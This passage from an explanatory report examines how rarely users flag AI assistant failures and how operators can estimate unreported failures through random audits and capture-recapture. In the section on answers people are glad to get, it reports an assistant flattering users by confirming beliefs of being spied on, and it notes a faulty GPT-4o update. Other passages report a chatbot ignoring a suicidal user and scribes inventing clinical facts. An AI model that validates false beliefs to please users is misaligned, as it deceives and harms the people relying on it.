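*The Decision to Verify* (2026) found that when a chatbot gave a wrong answer, participants who said they were familiar with the topic were worse at finding the right one, as were those who trusted chatbots more. Participants who were more sceptical or more digitally literate did better. An operator therefore gains little by giving more weight to flags from users who say they know the subject well.

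### How often users object in real conversations

People object to answers far more often in the chat than through rating buttons. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) studied 489,283 pairs of an assistant's answer and the user's next message, from two public collections of conversations. In 368,644 of these pairs, the user was responding to a checkable claim or recommendation. A language model classified each of those responses as accepting the answer, checking it ("What is your source?"), or challenging it by disputing the answer or proposing a correction.

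Users checked or challenged the assistant's output in 28.7% of cases, while developers in *Reading Between the Lines* rated 0.6% of turns. The gap suggests that users don't submit many of their complaints through the button because they have already typed them in the conversation.

The 28.7% is not an estimate of flag sensitivity, because the study didn't assess which answers were wrong. Some of the objections were surely mistaken, and some people who seemed to accept an answer may have checked it elsewhere. The study also leaves out every answer that got no reply, including those that made someone give up. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the replies the model had labelled as checking or challenging, but nobody measured how many such replies the model missed.

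The objections were very unevenly spread across conversations. Among conversations with at least five exchanges of this kind, users in the most sceptical tenth objected to more than 70% of answers. That tenth included 14% of the conversations that began with a request for technical help, compared with 5% of those about writing. An operator that collected these objections would therefore learn much more about its assistant's code than about its writing.

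Some users may not check answers because they have no source to check them against. Biswas and Lin estimate, after allowing for errors in their word-matching, that roughly a fifth of answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority. Only 1.3% contained a web address, although the collections may have lost some links.

*Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) covers a broader set of difficulties. The Stanford team analysed 249,834 conversations that Anthropic sampled at random from two weeks of Claude website use in April and May 2026. The researchers never saw the conversations. Anthropic ran their questions through Clio, a tool that uses a language model to label each conversation and reports only group totals.

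Almost half of the conversations (49.7%) contained friction, which the researchers define as anything that slowed the user's progress. In 42% of those, both the user and the model contributed, typically because the user made a vague request and the model misread it. The model alone caused the friction in 39%, mostly because it couldn't do what the user wanted, and the user alone caused it in 19%. Invented facts account for only 8.3% of the conversations with friction. That figure probably reflects how often users notice invented facts more than how often the model invents them, because an invented fact that the user believes doesn't slow them down.

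When friction arose, users tried to fix it 79% of the time, often successfully. Conversations ended productively 77% of the time when a user corrected a factual error and 82% of the time when a user challenged the model's reasoning. This is good for users, but it means the operator receives fewer flags, because someone who has persuaded the assistant to correct an answer has little reason to report the original error. Operators can find some of these cases by searching conversations for corrections, provided they have told users that they do so.

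Shao and colleagues also compared users' behaviour across four tiers of risk, from throwaway questions to work such as contracts and regulatory filings, where a mistake is irreversible or very costly. As the stakes rose, fewer users accepted answers as they were. But critical requests for specific changes were most common in the second-lowest tier, at 18%. In the highest tier, users criticised and reworked answers less than in the tier below, and more of them (21%, up from 11%) mainly asked for explanations.

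Shao and colleagues worry that human oversight may weaken where it matters most. The requests for explanation may also show that users are taking care. Both may be true, because a person who doesn't know contract law can ask what a clause means but can't tell that it is the wrong clause. If so, users will often need knowledge of the subject to notice the highest-stakes failures. The percentages are rough, because the researchers tested each labelling instruction on just ten conversations and revised it until the model's labels matched their own.

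For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had language models annotate 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The models found a failure in 63% of the conversations, and in 79% of those the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Much of this silence occurred because most of the conversations contained only one user message, so the user never wrote anything after seeing the answer. In longer conversations with a failure, the user gave no sign of it 50% of the time.

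Silent failures include the "confidence trap", in which the assistant states something false with complete certainty and the user accepts it, and the "silent mismatch", in which it answers a slightly different question from the one the user meant, but plausibly enough that the user doesn't remark on it. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where the code either runs or doesn't, and silent mismatches with creative writing.

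Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts. The failure rate fell from 42% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible. That second finding is weak because users never read the new answers and so could not have objected to them.

Potts and Sudhof's other study, *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026), sorted about 21,000 conversations by how skilfully the person used the assistant. The most fluent users met failures in 64% of their conversations and the least fluent in 24%, largely because fluent users attempted harder tasks. But 86% of the least fluent users' failures were invisible, compared with 22% for the most fluent. At these rates, the most fluent users would give some sign of failure in about 50 of every 100 conversations, and the least fluent in three or four.

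Part of that contrast follows from the method. The model rated users' fluency from the same conversations and counted pushing back and refining answers as signs of fluency. Users who object will also have more visible failures. Either way, most of the complaints an operator receives will come from people who are already good at getting what they need.

### Answers that people are glad to get

Users may even reward some failures. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations from one week on the Claude website in December 2025 for "disempowerment potential". A conversation has this potential if it could leave someone with false beliefs or lead them to hand over moral judgements or personal decisions to the assistant. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the conversations, and its ratings were within one step of a human's on a four-step scale more than 95% of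 the time.

About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, one in 2,100 to distort their value judgements, and one in 6,000 to distort their actions. When beliefs were at risk, it was most often because the assistant agreed too readily. Some users described being followed or spied on, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" and treated coincidences as evidence. Outright fabrication was much less common.

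Sharma and colleagues examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

The researchers then looked at conversations that showed signs the harm had actually happened. Ratings fell well below average when users had acted on the assistant's words or adopted its value judgements, and these users often expressed some regret. Ratings stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief. Most of those users still held the belief, so they had no reason to complain.

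The comparison has limits. "Potential" covers conversations that may have done no harm, and a competent reviewer wouldn't call all of them failures. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful reply. Anthropic notes in its summary that people tend to rate conversations that stand out, so the sample probably contains too many very good and very bad ones. But these limits do little to weaken the evidence against relying on user flags, because if users disliked being wrongly agreed with, some of that dislike should have shown up in half a million ratings.

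The potential for distortion also varies by subject. Roughly 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the distortions, compared with under 1% of those about software. Programmers complain readily, and their conversations are the least affected.

Public ridicule exposed the faulty GPT-4o update, but it is unlikely to help when the assistant confirms a user's private theory, because that user sees nothing to ridicule.

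### Harm that comes later or to someone else

Users turn against some answers once they see the results. Sharma and colleagues describe people who sent partners, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then came back to say that they regretted it immediately or that "it wasn't me". More knowledge would not have revealed these failures at the time, since the message may have looked fine until the recipient read it.

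The study could detect regret only when a user returned to the same conversation and expressed it. Many other users who felt regret presumably never did. A prompt that appears only right after the answer, like TalkBack's, could not have detected any of this regret. An operator can detect more of it by keeping the flag button active on old answers and, where an answer leads to an event with a known date, by asking again after the event. For example, a benefits assistant could ask once the applicant has received a decision.

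If the harm falls on someone else, the user may never find out. A SNAP client who misses out on food assistance because of an error by a caseworker's chatbot has probably never seen the chatbot. A doctor who signs a visit note drafted by an AI scribe may overlook a mistake that will harm only the patient. In Sharma and colleagues' data, beliefs about what other people think or feel were the most common target of distortion. If Claude calls a man a narcissist in a conversation with his girlfriend, he can't escalate the conversation from her account.

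Users can also miss failures that affect the person who set the assistant up, who is absent from the conversation. *EduWild* (2026) examines chatbots that teachers configured for their courses. In 900 conversations with adult learners, the chatbots broke the teachers' rules about how to proceed and where to stop more often than they gave incorrect content. A learner who doesn't know the rules can't notice when the chatbot breaks them, and may be delighted to get a finished answer where the teacher wanted only a hint.

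In these settings the operator needs complaints from people who aren't users. A benefits office could print contact details for complaints on its letters, and caseworkers could record each time a client comes back because the advice was wrong. Teachers could sample conversations themselves.

### Good answers that attract flags

Users also object to correct answers. On the 35 questions in the table, the caseworkers rejected 27% of the correct suggestions. They rejected at least 18.5% of the wrong ones, because anyone who answered correctly after a wrong suggestion must have rejected it. The true share could be considerably higher, since others may have rejected the wrong suggestion and then picked a different wrong option.

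Users given a flag button would doubtless use it on some correct refusals. Biswas and Lin found that users were about twice as likely to challenge the assistant, relative to accepting what it said, after an answer containing a refusal as after other answers. They were almost three times as likely to do so in conversations that began with a search for information. These figures account for differences in topic, length and model, but the study doesn't separate justified refusals from excessive ones. Shao and colleagues also found a group of users who responded to refusals by pressuring the assistant, claiming urgency or authority or appealing to emotion.

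Honest caution also attracts objections. When an assistant suggested that the user verify something, checking and challenging each rose by a little under a quarter relative to acceptance. Expressions of uncertainty had a smaller effect. An assistant that suggested verification less often might therefore draw fewer objections without being more accurate.

Correct but unwelcome answers are the hardest to distinguish from failures. Suppose the HR bot correctly tells an employee that she is not entitled to adoption leave. She has the same reason to press the button as a colleague who is wrongly told "no", and neither can tell whether her answer is correct. Sending both to a person is right for the employees, but the operator should expect many of these flags to be objections to the policy rather than reports of assistant errors. The operator should also count flags on refusals separately, because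 a rise in them may mean only that the assistant has become stricter.

### What users know that reviewers don't

A defender of user flags could reply that this evidence unfairly favours the experts, because the caseworker experiment had an answer key. In real use, the right answer often depends on facts about the user that no outside reviewer has, so users may catch failures that experts can't see.

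Good evidence supports part of this. In *Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, 2025), evaluators scored the safety of the same answers with and without information about the person asking. For highly vulnerable users, the answers scored 5 out of 7 without that information and 3 out of 7 with it. So a reviewer who sees only the text may approve an answer that is unsafe for the person who got it. Silent mismatches are similarly hard for a reviewer to spot, because only the user knows what she meant to ask.

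Automated reviewers don't close this gap. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 language models as judges of whether answers were safe. The models could learn from new information, but they seldom changed their verdict when the context went against their initial leaning.

Users can, however, know a fact without knowing that it matters. One of the SNAP questions asks whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which only older or disabled clients can do. Clients know their own age, but few know that the rule depends on it. Similarly, a patient may know which pills she takes but not that two of them interact. Kempermann found that neither adding the details users said they would disclose nor adding those that professionals considered relevant fully closed the gap between the two safety scores.

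Private knowledge can also make failures harder to catch. When a user asks whether her partner is manipulative, she is the only source of information about him, so no reviewer can contradict her account. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations of this kind are among those where the assistant is most inclined to give confident verdicts and the user is most inclined to accept them.

Users notice a failure when they both know the relevant fact and can see why it matters. For example, a user will notice that a recipe contains the nuts she said she was allergic to, or that a letter is addressed to the wrong landlord. Users miss failures that depend on a rule somebody else knows and they don't, even when they know the circumstances. To catch those failures, the operator has to combine the user's knowledge of the circumstances with the other person's knowledge of the rule, for instance by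 letting the reviewer ask the user a question before deciding.

A reviewer who doesn't know the user's circumstances may reject a valid flag, which makes flag precision look lower than it is. In a random audit, the same reviewer may pass an answer that was useless to the person who asked. Reviewers need a third verdict, "can't tell", so that the operator doesn't count these answers as good.

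## Estimating how many failures go unreported

AI scribes are software that listens to medical appointments and drafts the notes. Doctors who use them should be good at catching failures, because they were in the room and have the training to judge the draft, but they rarely send in reports. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied feedback from 470 physicians at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), who used a scribe from the company Abridge in 50,123 appointments between June 2024 and October 2025. The physicians left written feedback on 467 of those appointments, or 0.93%.

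The researchers set aside 77 of the feedback entries because they had nothing to do with safety, including praise for getting the "s" right in "restless legs syndrome" and fragments such as "Hi". Of the remaining 390, the largest group (72 entries) concerned wrong drug names, doses or instructions.

### Heavy and silent reporters

All 467 entries came from 55 physicians. The other 415 wrote nothing, while one physician wrote 151 entries, almost a third of the total.

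Such uneven reporting creates a selection effect. The researchers used software to sort the safety-related entries by topic, and the second-largest group, with 67 entries, was about sleep medicine. Physicians complained that notes left out symptoms of sleep disorders or the phone number of the sleep centre. The group appears to exist because one sleep specialist left a lot of feedback. The list of topics alone can't show whether the scribe is unusually bad at sleep medicine, because other specialists may have met just as many errors without reporting them.

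Dai and colleagues tried to correct for this by keeping at most 10 entries from each physician, a limit that affected five of them, and sorting again. The sleep group shrank to 13 entries. At most 10 of those could have come from the specialist, so at least three came from someone else, and the problem may not have been confined to one person's notes.

A cap limits the influence of heavy reporters, but it can't show what the 415 physicians who reported nothing would have said. Operators should at least count the people complaining as well as the complaints, since 67 complaints from one user call for a different response than 67 from 40 users.

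A lack of reports doesn't mean that physicians are satisfied either, since Dai and colleagues point out that they may correct an error without reporting it. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) includes editing data for 960 notes from a pilot at UC Davis Health, another Californian hospital system. Physicians changed a median of 9% of the words and left only 15% of the notes untouched, which suggests that they correct a good deal, although many of the changes were probably matters of style.

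The Davis team also asked its 31 physicians to assess some of their own notes on a short form that took a median of 38 seconds to complete. They assessed 356 notes and raised at least one concern about 32% of them. They found omissions in 18% and invented information in 11.5%. In 5.3%, there was an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected.

The gap between a third of notes at Davis and under 1% of appointments at UCSF resembles the gap between TalkBack's prompted ratings and the developers' unprompted ones. The comparison is loose because the two hospitals may have used different scribes, and the Davis physicians were early adopters who mostly rated fewer than the 20 notes requested.

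### Comparing reports with an audit

An independent audit produced similar results. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined 565 notes, most written in August 2026, that three commercial scribes produced from the same 142 consultations. AI models searched the notes for errors, and other AI reviewers then tried to reject each reported error. At least one error survived this review in 177 notes (31.3%). In one case, a patient with chest pain gave an inaudible answer about allergies, and the scribe recorded a definite allergy to aspirin. A later doctor might have withheld a drug the patient needed.

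It is tempting to divide 31.3% by 0.93% and conclude that physicians report one failure in 34. The figures don't support that, for several reasons:

- Fox and colleagues don't name the three products, so the Abridge scribe may be better or worse than any of them.
- The consultations were not live appointments. Many used actors as patients, and the researchers wrote 40 of the 142 themselves.
- The scribes had no access to patient records, which led them to invent names and sexes that a hospital's system might have filled in. Without the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with a failure falls to 24.8%.
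- A UCSF physician could comment on anything, including matters that the audit's reviewers would have dismissed.

The comparison supports an order-of-magnitude estimate. Even if the UCSF scribe failed only a third as often as the audited ones, about 10% of its notes would contain a failure, and the physicians' feedback would cover at most a tenth of those notes.

Hospitals have made better comparisons for other kinds of harm because they can check voluntary reports against the same patients' records. In *Active monitoring of antifungal adverse events in hospitalized patients*, researchers searched records for warning signs and found drug-related harm in about 28.75% of cases, while staff at the same hospital had voluntarily reported 0.77%. Healthcare professionals had reported only 2% of the adverse events in the records reviewed for *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records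 reported*.

American hospitals did much better in *Hospitals did not capture half of patient harm events*, for which the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) checked whether hospitals had recorded known cases of harm. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 49% of 266 events were missing from the hospitals' own systems, and the inspectors couldn't determine whether another 16% were there. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm.

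A reporting system may capture 2% of failures or closer to half, depending on the setting. An operator therefore has to measure flag sensitivity on its own system rather than rely on a figure from another.

Complaint rates can't be used as failure rates because they also depend on how readily users complain. *Ai2 Scholar QA* (2025), on a tool that answers questions from scientific papers, reports 2,433 ratings for about 30,200 questions. Of those ratings, 85% were positive, which leaves roughly 1.2 negative ratings per 100 questions. In *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records*, clinicians gave negative ratings to 22 of 815 answers, or 2.7%.

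### How the review standard changes the count

An operator has to decide what its reviewers will count as a failure before it can estimate how many it is missing. Fox and colleagues measured the effect of this choice.

Their reviewers had strict instructions to reject a suspected error whenever they could defend doing so. For a fifth of the notes, the researchers gave the same 1,295 suspected errors to one of the reviewing models again, with the same transcripts and settings, but asked it to keep anything that a reasonable reviewer would want to correct before signing the note. The share of suspected errors that the model confirmed rose from 9.3% to 79.0%, and the share of notes with at least one confirmed failure rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

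Changing the reviewer had a smaller but still large effect. A model from a different developer, given the strict instruction, found failures in 54.8% of the same notes.

The standard also affects which problems look most common. Under the strict instruction, the panel of reviewers confirmed only 4.3% of complaints that text was under the wrong heading, while the reviewing model confirmed 88.5% under the lenient one. The panel confirmed a comparatively high share of complaints about wrong doses, probably because a reviewer can check the number against the transcript.

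Neither standard gives the true failure rate. A physician on the research team upheld 20 of 21 confirmed errors without knowing the panel's verdicts, and an independent clinician upheld all 12 they reviewed. But the two also judged all 13 of the rejected errors mixed in to be genuine. This suggests that doctors apply a standard closer to the lenient one, although clinicians may just tend to agree with whatever error someone shows them.

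An operator therefore has to write down its standard for what counts as a failure, apply it to both flagged and unflagged answers, and publish it with any failure rate. If reviewers judge flagged answers more strictly or more leniently than unflagged ones, the estimate below will be wrong however many answers they read.

### Combining flags with a random audit

The most dependable way to estimate unreported failures is to review the flagged answers, review a random sample of the unflagged ones, and combine the results:

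unreported failures = unflagged answers × (failures in the sample ÷ answers in the sample)

flag sensitivity = confirmed flags ÷ (confirmed flags + unreported failures)

Suppose an assistant gives 100,000 answers in a month. Users flag 1,200 of them, and reviewers confirm 700 of those as failures. The reviewers then read a random sample of 1,000 of the 98,800 unflagged answers and find 60 failures.

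The sample has a failure rate of 6%, which implies about 5,930 unreported failures among the 98,800 unflagged answers. Adding the 700 flagged failures gives a total of about 6,630, so the assistant fails on 6.6% of answers. Flag sensitivity is 700 ÷ 6,630, or about 11%.

Another random sample would have contained a slightly different number of failures. For a rate of 6% in a sample of 1,000, the usual 95% margin of error is about 1.5 percentage points:

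1.96 × √(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.015

The true failure rate among unflagged answers is therefore probably between 4.5% and 7.5%. That means about 4,500 to 7,400 unreported failures and a flag sensitivity of roughly 9% to 14%. The next table shows how the range narrows with a larger sample, assuming the sample's failure rate stays at 6% and each review takes six minutes.

| Unflagged answers reviewed | Reviewing time | Unreported failures | Flag sensitivity |
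|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 25 hours | 3,000 to 8,800 | 7% to 19% |
| 1,000 | 100 hours | 4,500 to 7,400 | 9% to 14% |
| 4,000 | 400 hours | 5,200 to 6,700 | 10% to 12% |

Halving the margin of error takes four times as much work. For most operators, a sample of 1,000 is enough to show that users miss or ignore the great majority of failures, and the extra 300 hours would be better spent fixing failures.

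Epidemiologists have worked out the theory behind this method. *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting* (Doerfler, Mao and colleagues, 2025) estimates how many breast cancer patients in the Atlanta area have had a recurrence. It combines hospitals' reports of recurrences with a random sample of 200 patients whose records specialists examined. The reports record only positive cases, just as flags record only dissatisfaction. The method works however unrepresentative the reports are, because the random sample shows what they missed.

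*Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) extends the method to reports that are sometimes wrong. It multiplies the number of reports by the share that are correct, which for an assistant is flag precision. An operator with too many flags to review can therefore check a random sample of them. If reviewers read 300 of the 1,200 flags and confirmed 175, the estimate would still be 700 correct flags, with a little more uncertainty.

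Ge and colleagues also show how to handle several reporting channels at once. An operator might receive thumbs-down ratings, support emails and complaints typed into the chat. It can treat an answer as flagged if it appears in at least one channel, however much the channels overlap.

When users flag only 11% of failures, their flags do little to improve the estimate of total failures. A random sample of 1,000 from all 100,000 answers would give a margin of error of about 1,540 failures, compared with 1,450 for the combined method. The combined method would help far more if users flagged most failures, because the sample would then be needed only to estimate the few they missed.

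### What can go wrong with the sample

*A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (2022) applies the same method to voluntary disease testing. It recommends drawing the random sample after the voluntary testing has closed, so that being selected can't influence who comes forward. An operator should likewise wait to draw its sample until most flags have arrived, perhaps a week after the answers, and shouldn't tell users in the meantime that their conversation is under review.

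The same paper requires that very few people be unreachable or refuse to take part. For an assistant, the unreachable people are users who have deleted their conversations or whose contracts forbid staff to read them. If reviewers can't read a fifth of all conversations, the estimate applies only to the other four-fifths. The unreachable users may well ask about more sensitive matters, so the operator shouldn't assume that the assistant's answers to them fail at the same rate.

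Even a low rate of reviewer error can distort the result substantially, because good answers greatly outnumber bad ones. If reviewers wrongly reject just 2% of good answers, about 19 of the 60 failures in the sample are actually good answers. The estimate of unreported failures should then be about 4,000 instead of 5,930, and flag sensitivity would be about 15%. Having a second reviewer check every apparent failure in the sample would catch many of these mistakes and require only 60 extra reviews, but it would not find failures that the first reviewer overlooked.

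When reviewers can't judge some answers, the honest course is to publish the failure rate as a range. If a sample of 1,000 unflagged answers contains 60 failures and 40 answers marked "can't tell", the failure rate is between 6% and 10%, before accounting for sampling error.

A change in the reviewers' standard can affect the estimate more than all of this. Suppose reviewers with a looser definition of failure confirm 900 of the 1,200 flags and find 200 failures in the same sample. Estimated unreported failures rise to 19,760 and flag sensitivity falls to about 4%, although neither the assistant nor its users have changed. Sensitivity would probably fall in practice too, since users have little reason to report the minor faults that the looser definition adds.

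### A random check on a Parkinson's chatbot

Very few operators have published such a check on a live assistant. *Real-world use and evaluation of a generative AI chatbot for Parkinson's disease* (Lange, Mardi and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 2,035 conversations from the first 129 days of a public chatbot in Germany. Users gave feedback in 267 conversations, 28 of which included negative feedback.

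A separate AI model screened every conversation and flagged 212 for review. Adding the 28 that had drawn negative feedback brought the total to 224, since some conversations were in both groups. A first reviewer passed 45 of these to two neurologists, who confirmed critical failures in five. Three of the five cases involved users who had expressed suicidal thoughts, and in one of those the chatbot offered no crisis contacts. The researchers mention negative feedback from the user in only one of the five cases, where the chatbot had given wrong information about a clinical trial.

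The neurologists then read 100 conversations chosen at random from the 1,803 that the screening model had rated "good". Four contained critical failures. In one, the chatbot had recommended an inappropriate drug for dementia, and in another it had confused two Parkinson's medicines.

At a rate of four in 100, about 72 of the 1,803 "good" conversations had a critical failure, with a 95% range of 29 to 177 (1.6% to 9.8%). Users and screening software together had led the reviewers to five critical failures. Lange and colleagues warn against adding the five and the four together, because the reviewers examined all the conversations in the group that produced the five but only a small sample of the group that produced the four. They also decline to estimate a rate for the whole service, because the random sample left out conversations that the model had rated less than good.

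### Failures too rare for a sample

The Parkinson's sample contained no mishandled suicidal conversations, although the service had at least three. With 100 conversations, that isn't surprising.

When a random sample of n answers contains no failures of a certain type, the 95% upper bound on the frequency of that failure is about 3/n. If the failure occurs in a share p of answers, the chance that the sample contains none is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. A clean sample of 100 answers is therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3%, and a clean sample of 1,000 with a rate of up to about 0.3%, or 300 failures per 100,000 answers.

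If a failure occurs once in 10,000 answers, an assistant that gives 100,000 answers a month will produce about ten such failures a month. A random sample of 1,000 answers has less than a 10% chance of containing one. Reviewers would need to read about 30,000 answers to have a 95% chance of finding one, which would take 3,000 hours at six minutes per answer.

Flags can be much more effective here because they can come from any conversation. If users flag 11% of these failures, the same rate as for failures overall in the example, the chance that at least one of the ten gets flagged is about 69%. For a failure this rare, a flag may be the only evidence the operator gets, so a reviewer shouldn't dismiss it just because the monthly audit found nothing similar. This estimate assumes that users can recognise the failure, and if they can't, all ten cases in a month may go unflagged.

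A rare flag shows that a failure exists but gives little information about how common it is. Drug-safety specialists often face this problem when a side effect appears only after a drug goes on sale. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that regulators advise against using the rate of voluntary reports to estimate a side effect's frequency. They recommend the 3/n rule, which divides 3 by the number of patients in the trials. This can make a side effect look more common than it is, because the result is an upper limit, not a best estimate.

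The operator can use both figures to bound the number of failures. If users flag three cases of a failure and reviewers confirm them, while a random sample of 1,000 contains none, there were at least three cases that month and probably no more than about 300. This range is wide, but it may be enough to decide whether to act. Three cases would justify an immediate fix if the chatbot had ignored a suicidal user each time, but odd formatting could wait.

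Reviewers can narrow the range without reading more answers by sampling only where the failure can occur. Suppose a dangerous dosing error could appear only in answers about medication, which make up 2,000 of the 100,000. If reviewers read 500 of those at random and find no such error, the upper limit is about 12 cases. If they instead sampled 500 from all the answers and found none, the limit would be about 600.

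Some failures are of types nobody has thought to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) estimates the chance that the next output will contain a type of failure that hasn't yet appeared. It builds on the Good–Turing estimate, which statisticians devised for problems such as estimating how likely the next animal is to belong to a new species. The Good–Turing estimate is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of observations. If an audit of 1,000 answers finds 12 types of failure that each occur once, the chance that the next answer shows a new type is about 12 in 1,000, or 1.2%.

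The ordinary error margins become unreliable if testers check this figure as they go and stop once it is low enough. Li and colleagues give an upper limit that stays valid however often testers check it. They designed the method for testing before release, but an operator could apply it to a random audit of live answers. It wouldn't work on user flags alone, because from those it could at best predict new types of failure that users report.

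### Estimating from two detection channels

Some operators can't run a random audit, for instance because they have promised users not to read unflagged conversations. They may still have another way to detect failures besides user reports, such as software that checks answers automatically. Capture-recapture is a method for estimating the total number of failures from two such sources.

Biologists use it to count animals. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back, and later make a second catch. If a tenth of the second catch carries marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish. For failures, the formula is:

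N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

Here n₁ is the number of failures that users flagged, n₂ the number that the software found, m the number that both found, and N the estimated total. The operator has to record which answers each channel caught, since totals alone don't reveal the overlap. When the overlap is small, statisticians prefer a version by Chapman that adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

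N = (n₁ + 1) × (n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

Both versions assume that the channels are independent, meaning that the software is no more likely to find a failure that users flag than any other failure. This is rarely plausible for AI answers. Users and the software can both easily detect a reply in the wrong language, and both may miss a subtly wrong dose.

The next table shows the effect for a hypothetical assistant with 6,600 failures, about as many as in the earlier example. Users and software each find half of the 1,000 obvious failures but only 200 of the 5,600 subtle ones.

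| | Actual failures | Flagged by users | Found by software | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 250 |
| Subtle | 5,600 | 200 | 200 | 7 |
| Total | 6,600 | 700 | 700 | 257 |

The formula gives 700 × 700 ÷ 257, or about 1,900 failures, less than a third of the real number. The overlap is large because both channels find the same obvious failures, and a larger overlap lowers the estimate. An operator might conclude that users flag 37% of failures when they actually flag 11%.

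Public-health researchers have the same problem with registers of disease and injury. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* notes that the hospital doctors who code a diagnosis are often also responsible for reporting it to other registers, so a case in one source is more likely to appear in another. It recommends using at least three sources, which lets researchers check some of the dependence between them. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* explains that researchers can't test the independence assumption directly with only two sources.

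The estimate can also be too high. If the software blocks most of the bad answers it detects, users never see those answers and can't flag them. This makes the overlap artificially small, which inflates the estimate.

Both channels must also record the same kind of event. In *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, 441 patients had an adverse event in their records and 348 were the subject of a complaint, legal claim or incident report, but only 16 were in both groups. The formula would give nearly 9,600 patients with adverse events. That number is meaningless because many people complained about things that the record reviewers wouldn't have classed as adverse events. For an assistant, reviewers should confirm the failures from each channel against one standard before counting the overlap.

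A random audit solves the independence problem because chance alone decides which answers reviewers read. If they read 1,000 of the 100,000 answers in the earlier example, they should find about 66 failures, of which users will have flagged about seven. The formula then gives 700 × 66 ÷ 7, or 6,600, which is correct. But the estimate depends heavily on how many flagged failures the sample includes. With four it would be 11,550, and with ten it would be 4,620. The direct calculation is therefore better for an operator that can run a random audit. Other operators may still use capture-recapture with flags and software, but they should treat the result as a minimum if both mainly catch obvious failures.

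## Designing for users with low literacy

A flag sensitivity of 11% is an average, so an operator could reach it while receiving almost no flags from its least educated users. These users may face an obstacle at every step between a failure and a flag.

A trial in rural Rajasthan, in northern India, illustrates these obstacles. Ramjee, Chhokar and colleagues (2024), in *ASHABot*, tested a WhatsApp chatbot for ASHAs, village women who do basic health work after three to four weeks of training. The bot used GPT-4 to write answers in Hindi from government handbooks and could send and receive speech. Twenty ASHAs had access to it for 107 days. Fifteen nurse-midwives who supervise such workers agreed to take the questions it couldn't answer.

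### Separating literacy from other obstacles

Ramjee and colleagues describe ASHAs as low-literate, yet 15 of the 18 they interviewed had reached at least twelfth grade. Some could read Hindi but found it hard to type. Many avoided WhatsApp's voice messages because they weren't used to holding a button down while speaking, and dictated through the phone's keyboard instead. They also hesitated to ask nurses and doctors simple questions, having been scolded by them for not knowing the basics. Of these problems, only the difficulty with typing has much to do with literacy, and it is partly due to the keyboard.

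Different obstacles to escalation need different remedies. A recorded voice helps someone who can't read a menu, but it doesn't help someone who fears that her supervisor will hear about the complaint.

| Obstacle | Effect on flagging | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty reading | The user can't compare the answer with a leaflet or read the button's label | Spoken answers and prompts, pictures |
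| A language the assistant handles badly | The assistant mishears the question, and the user can't phrase the complaint | Reviewers who speak the language and can hear the recording |
| Little experience with apps | The user doesn't find the button or know what it does | One fixed button, demonstrated in person |
| Low status relative to the provider | The user doesn't want to criticise | Factual questions from someone with no stake in the answer |
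| A shared phone or a helper | Somebody else sees the complaint or decides whether to make it | Private reporting, and a record of whom the advice was for |

### What happens at each link

Users usually can't notice a wrong answer unless they have something to check it against. At first, ASHAs asked the bot questions they already knew the answers to, or looked up its answers in their handbooks. They did this less as they came to trust it. The bot's welcome messages mentioned its partnership with the state health ministry, and one ASHA explained that "whatever the government says is correct". ASHAs said they were more inclined to believe the bot than their nurse if the two disagreed.

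The ASHAs had all attended a short training session that warned them about errors and encouraged them to report any they found. In the interviews, only one recalled answers that contradicted what she believed, and the bot was right in both examples she gave.

The bot probably made some mistakes. In the pilot, staff of the partner charity judged 9 of its 299 substantive answers inaccurate and another 17 incomplete. At the same rate, about 40 of its roughly 1,350 answers to the ASHAs' clinical questions would have been inaccurate. The real number may be lower, because the researchers corrected the bot's source material after the pilot and many of the ASHAs' questions were ones the bot had suggested. Still, the interviews record no case of an ASHA catching a wrong answer.

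Some users keep quiet because they don't know who can read their messages. One ASHA typed a question about menstruation and deleted it because she thought the man who had introduced her to the bot was writing the replies. Another didn't ask about domestic violence because she feared someone would trace the question back to her. Neither woman got an answer she could have flagged, so such failures don't appear even in a random audit.

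Other users are willing to report but can't. When the bot failed to answer a spoken question, it displayed its transcript of the question so that the ASHA could spot the error and try again. This only helps users who can read the transcript. Many ASHAs also regularly cleared their WhatsApp chats because their phones were short of storage. Users can't flag an answer they have deleted, even if the flag button stays active on old answers.

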